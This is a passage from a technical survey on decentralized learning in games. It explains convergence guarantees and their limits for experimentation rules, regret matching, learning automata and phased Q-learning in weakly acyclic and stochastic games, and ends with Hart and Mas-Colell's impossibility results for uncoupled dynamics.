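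With long phases and rare experiments, the list almost always contains exactly the agent's better replies to the others' baselines. The baselines then follow the better-reply process with inertia, with each step taking a whole phase, and this process settles in every weakly acyclic game. The phases don't need to start together or have equal length, because inertia sometimes keeps all the baselines fixed for long enough.

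The guarantee is the same as for simple experimentation, and it holds for noise that averages out to zero. Its conditions are more specific. Scale the rewards so that they span a range of 1, and let $\alpha$ be a number just below the smallest gap between two different rewards of the same agent. The tolerance must lie between 0 and $\alpha$, the phases must be long enough, and the chance that anyone experiments in a given round must satisfy

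$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^n < \min\left\{\frac{\delta}{4},\ \frac{\alpha-\delta}{4},\ 1-p\right\}.$$

In the server game, delays run from 10 to 60 ms and the smallest gap is 10 ms, so $\alpha$ is about 0.2. With $\delta = 0.1$, each agent may experiment in at most 0.8% of rounds. Collecting 100 trials of the other server then takes 12,500 minutes, or almost nine days. Agents that knew their better replies needed 2.4 minutes on average to settle from the all-fast start. If each of those minutes becomes a phase of almost nine days, agents that see only their own reward need about three weeks.

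Marden and colleagues also simulated 1,000 drivers choosing among four routes, with $\varepsilon$ at 0.25%. Without noise, simple experimentation brought the drivers close to equilibrium within 10,000 rounds. For noisy travel times, they used sample experimentation with phases of 500,000 rounds and plotted about 60 phases, or 30 million rounds. Most drivers ended up on the equilibrium route under both rules, though noise disturbed simple experimentation more.

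This simulation is encouraging, but it doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. With 1,000 drivers, somebody experiments in most rounds. Each driver also tries each alternative route only about 400 times per phase, so its average for that route is typically off by about 0.015, which is more than the tolerance of 0.002. The rule seems to work at least roughly in some cases the proof doesn't cover.

### Regret with a fading memory

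Agents can do better if they also know what their other actions would have earned. Marden (2007), in *Learning in Large-Scale Games and Cooperative Control*, presents a family of rules for this case, developed with Gürdal Arslan and Jeff Shamma. They modify regret matching in two ways. First, old regrets fade. Agent $i$'s regret for not having played action $b$ changes by

$$R_i^b(t+1) = (1-\rho)\,R_i^b(t) + \rho\,\big[r_i(b, a_{-i}(t)) - r_i(a(t))\big],$$

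where $\rho$ sets the speed of forgetting. With $\rho = 0.1$, a regret loses nine tenths of its weight in 22 rounds. Second, agents have inertia. An agent that does not repeat its last action picks at random among the actions with positive regret, or among all its actions if none has positive regret.

In any weakly acyclic game without ties, agents that follow such a rule reach a pure equilibrium with probability one and stay there. A game has no ties if an agent never earns exactly the same from two of its actions while the others keep theirs fixed. The formula suggests why the agents can stop switching completely. Suppose each agent has switched to its part of an equilibrium because its regret for that action was positive. While it plays the action, this regret shrinks but never reaches zero. Its regrets for all other actions eventually become negative, because those actions would have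 earned less, so the agent has only one action left to pick.

Marden tested the rule on a game in which three agents share one reward and both pure equilibria pay 2. Ordinary regret matching guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium, and in this game some of those pay 0 on average. With fading memory and inertia added, every simulation ended at one of the two pure equilibria.

These agents are not oblivious, however, because they need the payoff vector. With it, they never have to experiment, so their play can settle permanently.

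### Why plain learners can oscillate

Two older and simpler rules lack these safeguards. In fictitious play, each agent makes a best reply to the frequencies with which the others have played their actions so far, so it has to see those actions. In Q-learning, it needs only its own rewards. The standard example of their failure is Shapley's game, which Abdallah and Lesser (2008), in *A Multiagent Reinforcement Learning Algorithm with Non-linear Dynamics*, use as a benchmark:

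| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Row 2 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Row 3 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

In the only equilibrium, both agents play each action a third of the time. Suppose they start at row 1 and column 2, where the row agent earns 1. The column agent's best reply is column 3. The row agent then prefers row 2, and best replies continue through all six cells where an agent earns 1.

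Under fictitious play, the agents cycle through the same six cells more and more slowly. If an agent keeps its action in a tie, the first eight stretches at a single cell last 1, 2, 4, 7, 12, 19, 29 and 44 rounds. An agent switches only when the new evidence outweighs everything it saw before, and that takes longer each time. In the long run, each stretch is about 1.47 times as long as the one before and makes up nearly a third of the whole history by the time it ends, so even the long-run frequencies never settle.

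Q-learning is designed to find one best action, but the equilibrium in Shapley's game requires randomising. Abdallah and Lesser describe the problem from the view of an oblivious agent, whose first action pays 10 and second pays 8. Later, because the other agent has changed, the first pays 7 and the second pays 9. In Shapley's game, when the row agent has found the action that pays 1, the column agent is earning 0. The column agent occasionally tries other actions, finds a better one and switches to it, which leaves the row agent with 0.

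Some rules that adjust probabilities gradually do better. Abdallah and Lesser's rule takes smaller steps as an agent comes close to always or never playing an action. In their experiments, it converged in Shapley's game using only the agents' own rewards, where an earlier rule by Bowling had failed to converge. They could not prove that their rule converges, even for two agents with two actions each.

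Shapley's game has no pure equilibrium, so it is not weakly acyclic and the guarantees above do not apply. Plain learners can also fail in weakly acyclic games, as the server agents did when they kept switching at the same time. Bokrantz's two players, who always both yielded or both refused, were in effect using fictitious play with identical evidence. Inertia or rare, independent experiments would let one agent switch without the others switching too.

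### Learning automata with aspirations

A learning automaton is an agent that stores a probability for each action and raises the probability of the one it just played, usually by more if the reward was high. Because the probabilities change slowly, one noisy reward does little harm. But even an action with a low reward becomes more likely each time the agent plays it.

Chasparis (2025), in *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Weakly-Acyclic Games with Noisy Utility Measurements*, addresses this by giving each agent an aspiration level, a slowly updated average of its past rewards. If the latest reward $u$ reaches the aspiration level $\rho$, the agent reinforces the action in proportion to $u$. If it falls short, the agent uses a smaller number,

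$$\max\{h,\ u + \zeta(u-\rho)\},$$

where $h$ is a small positive floor and $\zeta$ sets how strongly disappointment counts. Besides this, the agent picks an action completely at random with a small probability $\lambda$, which is called a tremble.

Chasparis's simulations use a step size of 0.06, $h = 0.04$ and $\zeta = 30$. With these settings, if an agent plays two actions with equal probability, has an aspiration level of 5, and earns 5 from the first action, the probability of that action rises from 50% to 65%. If it earns 4, the probability rises only to 50.1%, compared with 62% without aspirations. An agent used to earning 5 therefore almost never settles on an action that earns 4. If its rewards fall permanently, its aspiration level falls too, and it can then settle on an action that earns 4.

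All rewards must be positive, so that every action the agent plays becomes at least slightly more likely. A delay of 30 ms therefore cannot be given as a reward of −30, but a processing speed can serve as the reward. Chasparis uses processing speed this way for programs that choose among processor cores, and proves that the resulting game, which closely resembles the server game, is weakly acyclic.

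A state is stochastically stable if the long-run share of time that agents spend in it does not vanish as trembles become ever rarer. Chasparis's main theorem is that in weakly acyclic games with positive rewards, only pure equilibria are stochastically stable, given small enough step sizes, a small enough floor $h$ and small, bounded noise. The theorem also requires that an agent lose reward whenever it leaves an equilibrium for a joint behaviour that is not one.

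Chasparis presents the rule as a way to handle noise without coordinated exploration phases. Marden and colleagues had already argued that their phases need not be synchronised, so the remaining advantage is that Chasparis's agents need no phases at all.

The simulations use a stag hunt in which both agents earn 5 if they hunt stag and 4 if they hunt hare. If they differ, the stag hunter earns 1 and the other earns 3. Hunting stag earns more on average only if the other agent does so more than 60% of the time, so hare is the safer choice. Automata without aspirations rarely both hunted stag, with or without noise. With aspirations, the share of rounds in which both hunted stag, averaged over ten runs for each simulation length, approached 100% as the simulations grew longer. In Young's model, by contrast, rare mistakes favour hare. This is a good result for the choice between equilibria,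 but the game is an easy test of weak acyclicity because it has no cycles and any joint behaviour that isn't an equilibrium is one move away from one.

### The price of experimenting

Oblivious agents that follow these rules keep leaving equilibrium because experiments and trembles never stop. One remedy is to let the experiment rate fall towards zero. For safe experimentation, Marden and colleagues suggest a rate of $t^{-1/n}$ in round $t$, where $n$ is the number of agents. This rate drops to 1% after a million rounds with three agents, but takes $10^{40}$ rounds to do so with twenty.

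Larger groups also need lower experimentation rates. For 99% of rounds to be free of experiments in a group of 1,000, each agent can experiment only about once in 100,000 rounds, which slows learning. Chasparis's step sizes involve a similar trade-off, since smaller steps make departures from equilibrium rarer but lengthen the wait to reach it. Chasparis concedes that this wait might be too long for engineering systems. One suggestion is to start with large steps and reduce them later.

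Marden and colleagues left open how fast their rules converge. Arieli and Young (2016), in *Stochastic learning dynamics and speed of convergence in population games*, consider such rules very slow except in special cases, because the agents repeatedly search the entire space of joint behaviours. Arieli and Young also studied large populations that make randomised better replies in weakly acyclic games. They found that the time to come close to equilibrium can grow exponentially with population size when chance affects each individual separately.

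## Does the guarantee hold when actions change the world the agents face?

So far the agents have played the same game in every round, whatever they did before. But real servers have queues, and if unfinished jobs stay on a server, crowding in one minute adds to delays in the next. An agent should therefore consider future queues as well as the present delay.

A stochastic game describes such situations. Besides agents and actions, it has a finite set of states, such as the backlog on the two servers. In each round, the agents see the current state $s$ and act simultaneously. The state and the joint action $a$ determine each agent's reward $r_i(s,a)$ and the probability of each possible next state. Agent $i$ tries to maximise its expected discounted reward,

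$$V_i(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r_i(s_t, a_t)\ \middle|\ s_0 = s\right],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten rounds away counts for about a third as much as one now.

Agents now choose policies instead of single actions. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state. If the backlog on each server can be low, medium or high, there are nine states, so each of the three agents has $2^9 = 512$ deterministic policies. Together they have about 134 million joint behaviours.

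Arslan and Yüksel extend weak acyclicity to stochastic games by treating each deterministic policy as an action. A policy is a best reply if, from every starting state, it earns the agent at least as much as any other policy would while the other agents keep theirs. The rest of the definition stays the same.

The better-reply proof still works because the number of joint behaviours is finite. But agents have more trouble identifying a better reply, since a policy's effects can take many rounds to appear.

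### Q-learning in phases

In Q-learning, an agent keeps a table with one number $Q_i(s,a_i)$ for each state and action. This number estimates the agent's total discounted reward if it takes action $a_i$ in state $s$ and acts as well as possible afterwards. After receiving reward $r_i$ and seeing the next state $s'$, the agent updates the estimate:

$$Q_i(s,a_i) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q_i(s,a_i) + \eta\left[r_i + \gamma \max_b Q_i(s',b)\right].$$

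The step size $\eta$ sets how far the new evidence moves the old estimate. Suppose the old estimate is 20, the agent earns 3, and its highest estimate in the next state is 10. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the bracket equals 12, and with $\eta = 0.1$ the estimate falls to 19.2.

To keep agents that all learn at once from oscillating, Arslan and Yüksel use exploration phases, much like those in sample experimentation. In each phase, every agent does the following:

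1. It follows a fixed baseline policy with probability $1-\varepsilon$ in each round, and otherwise picks an action at random.
2. It updates its Q-table after every round.
3. At the end of the phase, it lists its near-best replies, which are the policies that pick an action within a tolerance $\delta$ of the best estimate in every state.
4. If its baseline policy is on the list, it keeps it. If not, it still keeps it with probability $\lambda$, the inertia, and otherwise switches to a random policy from the list.
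5. It resets its Q-table and starts the next phase.

Within a phase, the other agents' baselines and experimentation rates don't change, so the probabilities that link an agent's actions to its rewards and to the next state stay fixed too. The agent therefore faces an ordinary single-agent problem, which Q-learning can solve. If the phases are long enough, the baselines then follow the best-reply process with inertia.

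Arslan and Yüksel's main theorem applies to any stochastic game that is weakly acyclic under best replies, given two further conditions. Every state must be reachable from every other through some sequence of joint actions, and $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ must be positive but smaller than certain thresholds. Then, for any probability below 1, if the phases are long enough, the baselines are at a pure equilibrium with at least that probability in every sufficiently late phase. If the phases lengthen fast enough, the baselines settle permanently with probability 1.

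The first condition excludes irreversible actions. If an agent can permanently delete a shared database, no sequence of actions leads back to the earlier state, and the theorem doesn't apply. The second condition is hard to apply in practice because the thresholds depend on the game. The tolerance must be smaller than the smallest gap between the true values of two actions, and an oblivious agent cannot calculate that gap in advance.

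A second version of the algorithm works for better replies. In each phase, an agent compares its baseline with one randomly chosen alternative and may switch if the alternative looks better. This version also works in games like the 3×3 game with $t$ between 1 and 2, where best replies alone cannot leave the cycle.

### A prisoner's dilemma with memory

Arslan and Yüksel tested the first version on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each agent earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 2 and the other loses 1. The state is a signal of whether both cooperated in the previous round, and it is wrong 30% of the time. Each agent has four deterministic policies, so there are 16 joint behaviours. They ran the simulation once from each joint behaviour, for 1,000 policy updates, with 10% experimentation and 50% inertia. They also ran the idealised process, in which agents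 know their best replies.

| Rounds per phase | Share of updates at an equilibrium | Share of updates matching the idealised process |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 13% |
| 25 | 53% | 34% |
| 50 | 78% | 62% |
| 100 | 93% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 69% |
| 10,000 | 99.8% | 77% |
| 50,000 | 99.8% | 97% |

Phases of 100 rounds were therefore enough for agents to be at an equilibrium most of the time, even though the simulation departed from the theorem's conditions by using zero tolerance and not resetting the agents' Q-tables. But the game is very small, and each agent has to estimate only four numbers.

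According to Arslan and Yüksel, the game has two pure equilibria if the agents are patient and the signal is reliable. In one, both agents always defect. In the other, both cooperate after a signal of cooperation and defect otherwise.

The reported error rate seems too high for the cooperative equilibrium. Let $e$ be the error rate. An agent that defects after a good signal gains 1 now, but lowers the chance of another good signal by $1-2e$. At the cooperative equilibrium, a good signal is worth $1/(1-\gamma(1-2e))$ more than a bad one. Cooperation therefore pays only if

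$$\gamma(1-2e) \ge \tfrac{1}{2},$$

which requires an error rate below 25% however patient the agents are. Yet the results look like those of a game with two equilibria. With phases of 1,000 rounds, the agents were at an equilibrium 99% of the time but matched the idealised process only 69% of the time. If there were only one equilibrium, the two would nearly always coincide. The printed error rate is probably a mistake.

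The theorem doesn't say which equilibrium the agents reach. When both the cooperative and the defecting equilibrium exist, the conditional policy is the best reply to itself, and always defecting is the best reply to the other three policies. If both agents start with the conditional policy, which happens in one of the 16 starting positions, they keep it. If only one does, which happens in six, its best reply is to switch to always defecting, while the other agent's is to switch to the conditional policy. The first agent to switch alone determines the outcome, and with equal inertia this leads to cooperation half the time. All other starts lead to defection, so the idealised process reaches cooperation from only a quarter of random starts.

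*Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues, 2026) shows that the speed of updating can change these odds. At the end of a phase, each agent moves the Q-values that guide its behaviour only a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the newly learned ones. An agent may then need several phases to change its policy, and it tends to change sooner if the new values favour the new action by a wide margin. When two agents are about to switch in opposite directions, slow updating makes the outcome depend on which one switches first, instead of leaving it to a coin toss. A smaller $\alpha$ increased the likelihood of whichever outcome the value differences favoured, cooperation or defection.

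Learning errors can also affect cooperation. Martucci and colleagues cite earlier work by Barfuss and Meylahn in which noise from learning on finite batches of experience roughly doubled how often agents cooperated. Someone deploying such agents could therefore change how often they cooperate by adjusting settings that look purely technical, such as batch size.

Martucci and colleagues also prove convergence for any experimentation rate between 0 and 1, if the phases are long enough. Their agents estimate the value of policies that keep experimenting, so experimentation is no longer an error that must be kept small. But the game must be weakly acyclic among such policies, and the equilibrium the agents reach is an equilibrium among them. In the prisoner's dilemma, the experimentation rate affects whether a cooperative equilibrium exists.

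### Finding the best equilibrium for a team

Even agents that share one reward can settle at a poor equilibrium. *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2021) gives an example with two agents who each choose between two actions. It is an equilibrium for both to choose the first action or for both to choose the second, but one of these equilibria can be worse than the other by any amount.

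Their remedy resembles the aspiration levels of Chasparis's learning automata. At the end of each phase, an agent adds up the estimated values of its policy over all states and compares this score with its best score in recent phases. The agent rarely tries a random policy if the score is about as good, but does so much more often if the score is worse. As a result, the agents leave poor joint behaviours faster than good ones.

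In common interest games, where some joint behaviour is best for every agent at once, this rule finds such a behaviour with probability as close to 1 as desired. The prisoner's dilemma is not a common interest game, because each agent does best by defecting while the other cooperates. In weakly acyclic games without a common best outcome, a version of the rule still leads to an equilibrium.

Yongacoglu and colleagues simulated a two-agent team in a setting with two states, one best equilibrium and three worse ones. Phases lasted 5,000 to 10,000 rounds, and satisfied agents tried a random policy after one phase in a thousand. The team used its best joint behaviour more than 90% of the time.

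Larger teams are much harder, because the proof relies on agents finding the best joint behaviour by chance. If dissatisfied agents pick policies completely at random, the proof guarantees that the team spends at least the following share of phases at its best joint behaviour:

$$1-\frac{g}{g+1/M}.$$

Here $g$ is the sum of the satisfied agents' probabilities of trying a random policy, and $M$ is the number of joint behaviours. For three agents with 512 policies each, a guarantee of 99% requires $g$ to be about one in 13 billion. A team might do much better than this bound, especially if dissatisfied agents usually make best replies, but the proof doesn't establish this.

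### Phases without a shared clock

In Arslan and Yüksel's algorithm, all agents start and end their phases together. Companies that deploy agents separately are unlikely to arrange this. If a rival changes its policy halfway through an agent's phase, an estimate that averages all the evidence falls halfway between the old and new values. The agent may then choose a reply to a mixture of the two policies, which its rival never played.

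*Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2023) solves this problem by keeping the step size constant instead of shrinking it. With a step size of 0.01, evidence from before the change loses 90% of its weight within 230 updates after it. Inertia also helps, as it does in sample experimentation. With suitable settings, the agents are at equilibrium with probability as close to 1 as desired. However, a constant step size means that a noisy estimate never stops fluctuating.

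Another way to remove the shared clock is to have no phases. In *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (2026), agents update their policies after every round. Each agent's state changes independently of the others' states, though its rewards may depend on what the others do. This assumption would exclude agents that use the same servers, because their jobs affect a common queue. The joint frequencies of play approach a coarse correlated equilibrium, the weak standard that cycling agents in matching pennies also meet. Convergence to an approximate Nash equilibrium requires an additional stability condition on the game.

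### How long must a phase be?

Arslan and Yüksel prove that some phase length is sufficient but don't calculate it. Gao, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Games*, derive an explicit bound. With $n$ agents, up to $k$ actions each and an experimentation rate $\varepsilon$, it contains the factor

$$\left(\frac{k}{\varepsilon}\right)^{nH+1},$$

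where $H$ is the number of rounds within which suitable joint actions can lead from any state to any other. With two actions, 10% experimentation and $H = 1$, each additional agent multiplies this factor by 20.

The reason is that an important state may occur only if every agent happens to experiment with a particular action at the same time. With these settings, the chance of that in any round is one in 8,000 for three agents and about one in ten trillion for ten. The agents still need to visit the state often enough to learn what to do there. The bound is also larger for more patient agents, because it contains a term proportional to $1/(1-\gamma)^5$, which is 100,000 when $\gamma = 0.9$.

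These figures describe the worst case. In the prisoner's dilemma with memory, the first factor alone is 8,000, but phases of 100 rounds worked well. If the agents' normal behaviour takes them through all the relevant states, they don't need to wait for rare coincidences. Gao and colleagues also ran simulations in which one agent moved a marker vertically on a grid and the other moved it horizontally. The agents were more likely to reach an equilibrium with longer phases and with more phases, but the experiment had only two agents, so it provides little evidence about large groups.

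### Markov potential games

The best-known class of weakly acyclic stochastic games consists of Markov potential games. In such a game, one function $\Phi_s$ for each starting state $s$ tracks every agent's gains from changing its policy:

$$V_i^{(\pi_i',\,\pi_{-i})}(s) - V_i^{(\pi_i,\,\pi_{-i})}(s) = \Phi_s(\pi_i',\pi_{-i}) - \Phi_s(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}).$$

Here $\pi_i$ is agent $i$'s policy and $\pi_{-i}$ are the other agents' policies. A better reply raises the sum of these functions over all states, so better replies cannot cycle. Games in which all agents have the same rewards and discount factor belong to this class.

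A stochastic game can fail to be a Markov potential game even if the agents play a potential game in every state. The prisoner's dilemma with memory is an example. In a single round, defecting always gains an agent exactly 1, so the number of defectors is an exact potential. The rewards are also the same in both states. But suppose the error rate is 10% and the discount factor is 0.9, and compare total rewards after a signal of cooperation. The first agent always cooperates and the second always defects. The agents then change policies as follows:

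| Change of policy | Gain to the agent that changes |
|---|---|
| First agent switches to always defecting | +10.0 |
| Second agent switches to the conditional policy | −1.9 |
| First agent returns to always cooperating | −0.2 |
| Second agent returns to always defecting | +6.8 |

The agents are back where they started, so their gains would add up to zero if the game had an exact potential. They add up to 14.7, so the game has no exact potential, although it is still weakly acyclic. Similarly, the version of the server game with queues may not have a potential, even though the original does.

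When a Markov potential does exist, agents can learn without exploration phases. In independent policy-gradient methods, each agent gradually shifts its action probabilities in the direction that raises its own reward fastest. In a Markov potential game, that direction also raises the potential fastest among the changes open to the agent, so the potential rises if all agents take small enough steps together. Martucci and colleagues cite a proof by Leonardos and others that such methods converge at a polynomial rate in these games, meaning that the number of steps does not grow exponentially with the accuracy required.

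*Independent and Decentralized Learning in Markov Potential Games* (2022) uses two learning speeds instead of phases. Agents update their Q-values quickly and their policies slowly, so each agent's policy barely changes while the others estimate their values. In *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* (2026), independent agents that learn only from their own payoffs come close to equilibrium in games where any number of agents share all their interests, and in two-agent games where the agents' interests are directly opposed. Games where interests are only partly shared need other methods.

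### When agents barely affect each other's states

*Approximate Global Convergence of Independent Learning in Multi-Agent Systems* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which appeared at a conference in 2025, studies cooperative agents that want to maximise the sum of their rewards. Each agent sees only its own local state. Its reward depends only on that state and its own action, but other agents can influence how the state changes.

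The central quantity is the dependence level $\mathcal{E}$. To find it, one looks for the model that is closest to the real system among those in which each agent's state depends only on its own past state and action. $\mathcal{E}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any event in the next round. If it is zero, the agents face separate problems, and independent learning finds the best joint policy. Otherwise, for Q-learning, the total discounted reward eventually falls short of the best possible by at most

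$$\frac{8n\gamma\,\mathcal{E}}{(1-\gamma)^3}$$

for $n$ agents with rewards between 0 and 1, with high probability.

This bound is useful only if the agents are almost independent. With $\gamma = 0.9$, it exceeds the largest possible total reward unless $\mathcal{E}$ is below about 0.14%. Jin and colleagues tested systems with much higher dependence, where the bound is uninformative. They let two of three agents act as one, which gave dependence levels of 0.5, 0.75 or 0.875 depending on the pair. In 100 runs of each learning method, the pairing with the lowest level gave the best results, which supports the idea that less dependence helps.

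The Q-learning result also avoids the problem of agents reacting to each other while they learn. Each agent collects all its data in a single long phase, using one fixed policy, and switches to the policy it has learned only at the end.

### How far does this carry over to deep learning?

Deep reinforcement learning replaces the Q-table with a neural network, because many problems have too many states to list. The convergence proof depends on the table in two ways. First, an agent with a table can correct its estimate for one state without changing the others, but updating a network usually changes its estimates for many states. Second, the estimates must become accurate enough to rank the actions correctly in every state, because an agent can leave an equilibrium if its network persistently ranks them wrongly in even one state.

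Gao and colleagues partly extend the guarantee to agents that approximate their Q-values with a weighted sum of features instead of a full table. In general, these agents reach a joint behaviour in which each policy is a best reply according to that agent's own approximation, which need not be a real equilibrium. Jin and colleagues used neural networks in a simulation of electric-car charging and report that independent learning still came close to the best joint policy. This is encouraging, but the setting is cooperative and their theorems cover only agents that use tables.

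The assumption that every agent sees the whole state is also hard to meet. Agents from different companies might all see the backlog on shared servers, but not one another's waiting jobs. The same observation can then lead to different results depending on what is hidden, and how often each hidden situation occurs depends on the agents' policies. Yongacoglu and colleagues (2021) call partial observation an important direction for future research, and note that engineers have successfully applied methods designed for full observation to wireless networks where each device sees only part of the state.

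Finally, deep-learning agents often update their policies in small steps throughout training, so there are no long periods when every agent's policy is fixed. The soft updates of Martucci and colleagues are closer to this practice, since deep-learning methods use the same formula to stabilise their estimates. But the agents in that work still hold their policies fixed within each phase. A company that retrains its agent only every few months may come closer to the theory, if the agent doesn't adapt between updates.

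## What can no learning rule of this kind guarantee?

The guarantees so far cover only weakly acyclic games. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) proved that no uncoupled rule that adjusts behaviour smoothly and without randomness can bring agents to an equilibrium in every game. This holds even if every agent sees exactly how the others behave, including the probabilities with which they choose their actions.

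### Why knowing one's own rewards is not enough

One version of the proof uses a game by James Jordan in which three agents each choose between A and B. Agent 1 earns 1 if its choice differs from agent 2's, agent 2 if its choice differs from agent 3's, and agent 3 if its choice differs from agent 1's. An agent whose choice matches earns 0. In the only equilibrium, each agent chooses A or B at random with equal probability.

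Now suppose agent 3's reward for playing A when agent 1 plays B rises from 1 to 1.1. Agent 3 is willing to randomise only if A and B give it the same average reward, which now requires agent 1 to play A about 52% of the time. Agent 1's equilibrium strategy has therefore changed, although its own rewards have not.

Suppose agent 1 plays A 52% of the time while the others toss fair coins. In the changed game this is the equilibrium, so agent 1 must stay there. An uncoupled agent cannot tell the two games apart, so it also stays at 52% in the original game, where it should return to 50%. The same argument works for any probability near 50% and for each of the three agents. So in the original game, no agent corrects its own small deviations while the others are at equilibrium.

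This makes it impossible for the equilibrium to attract the agents reliably. Let $x_i$ be the probability that agent $i$ plays A, and $f_i$ the speed at which its rule changes that probability. Small deviations from equilibrium grow or shrink at three rates, which add up to

$$\frac{\partial f_1}{\partial x_1}+\frac{\partial f_2}{\partial x_2}+\frac{\partial f_3}{\partial x_3}=0,$$

because each term is zero. For all small deviations to die out at a steady rate, all three rates would have to be negative (or have negative real parts, if they are complex numbers). Numbers that add up to zero cannot all be negative.

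Theorists already knew that fictitious play and similar rules fail in some games. Hart and Mas-Colell assume nothing about what the agents seek, so the obstacle is missing information rather than the agents' habit of always seeking improvements, which had been the natural explanation. They also note that uncoupled agents can reach correlated equilibria, in which their actions are coordinated. They conclude, half-seriously, that there must be some coordination either in the equilibrium or in the rule that finds it.

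### One round of memory

Chance might help, because agents could try joint behaviours at random and stop when they hit an equilibrium. The difficulty is that no agent can recognise an equilibrium alone, since it knows only whether its own action is a best reply. In their 2006 paper, Hart and Mas-Colell therefore ask how much agents must remember. One round is too little, as this game shows:

| | Column agent plays L | Column agent plays C | Column agent plays R |
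|---|---|---|---|
| Row agent plays T | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Row agent plays M | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Row agent plays B | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

The only pure equilibrium is (T,L). In each of the other eight cells, exactly one agent is at a best reply. At (M,C), it is the row agent. In a second game, the column agent earns 2 at (M,C) and (T,C), and all other rewards are the same. There (M,C) is the only pure equilibrium, so a rule that always settles must keep the row agent at M after (M,C). An uncoupled agent that remembers only the last round cannot distinguish the two games, so it stays at M in the original one too.

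Similar arguments for the other cells show that an agent at a best reply must never move. The agents therefore can never reach (T,L) from any other cell. From (M,C), (M,R), (B,C) or (B,R), both agents would have to change at once, but one of them is already at a best reply and stays put. From (T,C) or (T,R), the column agent would have to move, but it already earns 1, the most it can get against T. The same reasoning applies to the row agent at (M,L) and (B,L).

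Agents with one round of memory can do no better than to keep an action that is a best reply and otherwise pick any action at random. In *Self-stabilizing uncoupled dynamics*, Jaggard, Lutz and colleagues (2014) show that, among games with a pure equilibrium, this rule works in every game of a given size only if there are two agents and one of them has just two actions. If every agent always has a single best reply, the rule also works for two agents with any number of actions, and for three agents if one of them has two actions.

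### Which games allow random search?

Yongacoglu and colleagues study the same rule game by game. They define a satisficing path as a sequence of joint behaviours in which agents already playing a best reply do not change, while the others may switch to any action, including one with a lower payoff. A game is generalised weakly acyclic if every joint behaviour has a satisficing path to a pure equilibrium.

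These are exactly the games in which the random rule reaches a pure equilibrium with probability one from every start. The proof is the same as for better replies, with satisficing paths in place of better-reply paths. Every weakly acyclic game is one of them, because the rule permits better replies.

The class also includes the earlier 3×3 game with $t = 0$, in which better replies can trap the agents in a cycle of four cells. Under the random rule, a dissatisfied row agent plays T a third of the time. Both agents are then dissatisfied, so both choose at random and may land on (T,L). From any of the four cells, they take 24 rounds on average to reach it.

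Yongacoglu and colleagues found that, for two agents, it is sufficient for the game to have a pure equilibrium that is strict for at least one of them, meaning that this agent would do worse by switching to any other action.

- If both agents are dissatisfied, they can jump to the equilibrium together.
- If only the column agent is dissatisfied, it can move to its part of the equilibrium. The row agent then has only one best reply, its own part, so it is either there already or free to move there.
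- If only the row agent is dissatisfied, it may have an action that makes the column agent dissatisfied, which leads to one of the first two cases. If it has no such action, the column agent is content whatever happens, and the row agent's best reply completes an equilibrium.

The equilibrium in the failing game is not strict for either agent, since each would still earn 1 if it alone switched actions. If the row agent earned 1.01 at (T,L), agents using the random rule would always settle.

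Such small changes don't always help with three agents. Hart and Mas-Colell give a game with three actions, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, in which everyone gets a payoff of 6 if all play $\gamma$, and any agent that switches alone does worse. Between $\alpha$ and $\beta$, each agent wants to differ from its predecessor. If the agents start at $\alpha$, $\beta$, $\alpha$, only one of them is dissatisfied at a time. If that agent tries $\gamma$, the other two are still content, so it has to move again before anyone else does. Two agents therefore never play $\gamma$ at once, so the group never reaches the outcome where all three do.

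Yongacoglu and colleagues rule out such traps with a stronger condition. It requires a strict pure equilibrium such that, whichever agents are fixed at their parts of it, the game among the remaining agents has only one pure equilibrium. The random rule then works because, whenever some agents are in place and others are not, at least one of those out of place is dissatisfied and can move into place. Checking the condition means examining 1,022 smaller games for ten agents and about $10^{30}$ for a hundred. Symmetric games, in which the agents are interchangeable, qualify whenever they have a pure equilibrium, which may be useful if several companies deploy copies of the same agent with the same goals.

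Agents can also combine this search with the phased Q-learning of Arslan and Yüksel. An agent whose policy isn't close to a best reply may then switch to any policy at the end of a phase. Yongacoglu and colleagues show that such a process settles in generalised weakly acyclic stochastic games.

### What more memory allows

Hart and Mas-Colell's two-round rule finds a pure equilibrium in any game that has one. It avoids the trap because even agents at a best reply keep moving until a round repeats, and only then does each agent check its own action. In the failing 3×3 game, if the first two rounds differ and neither is an equilibrium, the agents take about 100 rounds on average to settle.

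Jaggard and colleagues show that agents can settle without randomness in every game with a pure equilibrium. It is enough for them to remember the last three rounds, or the last two if every agent has at least four actions.

Mixed equilibria are harder to reach. Agents that remember only a fixed number of recent rounds cannot always make their choice probabilities converge to an approximate equilibrium, however large that number is. Suppose that two agents playing matching pennies have by chance both shown heads in every round they remember. The matcher should still toss a fair coin. But it would remember the same rounds if its opponent preferred to show heads, and then it should show heads every time. No rule based on those rounds alone can be right in both cases. Hart and Mas-Colell show that agents can solve this problem if their finite memory can hold something other than the latest rounds,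 because they can then store the probabilities they have settled on and stop updating them.

### When agents see only their own rewards

All these rules require agents to know whether they are playing a best reply. Oblivious agents can find out only by continuing to experiment, which is why, by Babichenko's theorem, no rule can guarantee that they converge permanently to pure equilibria.

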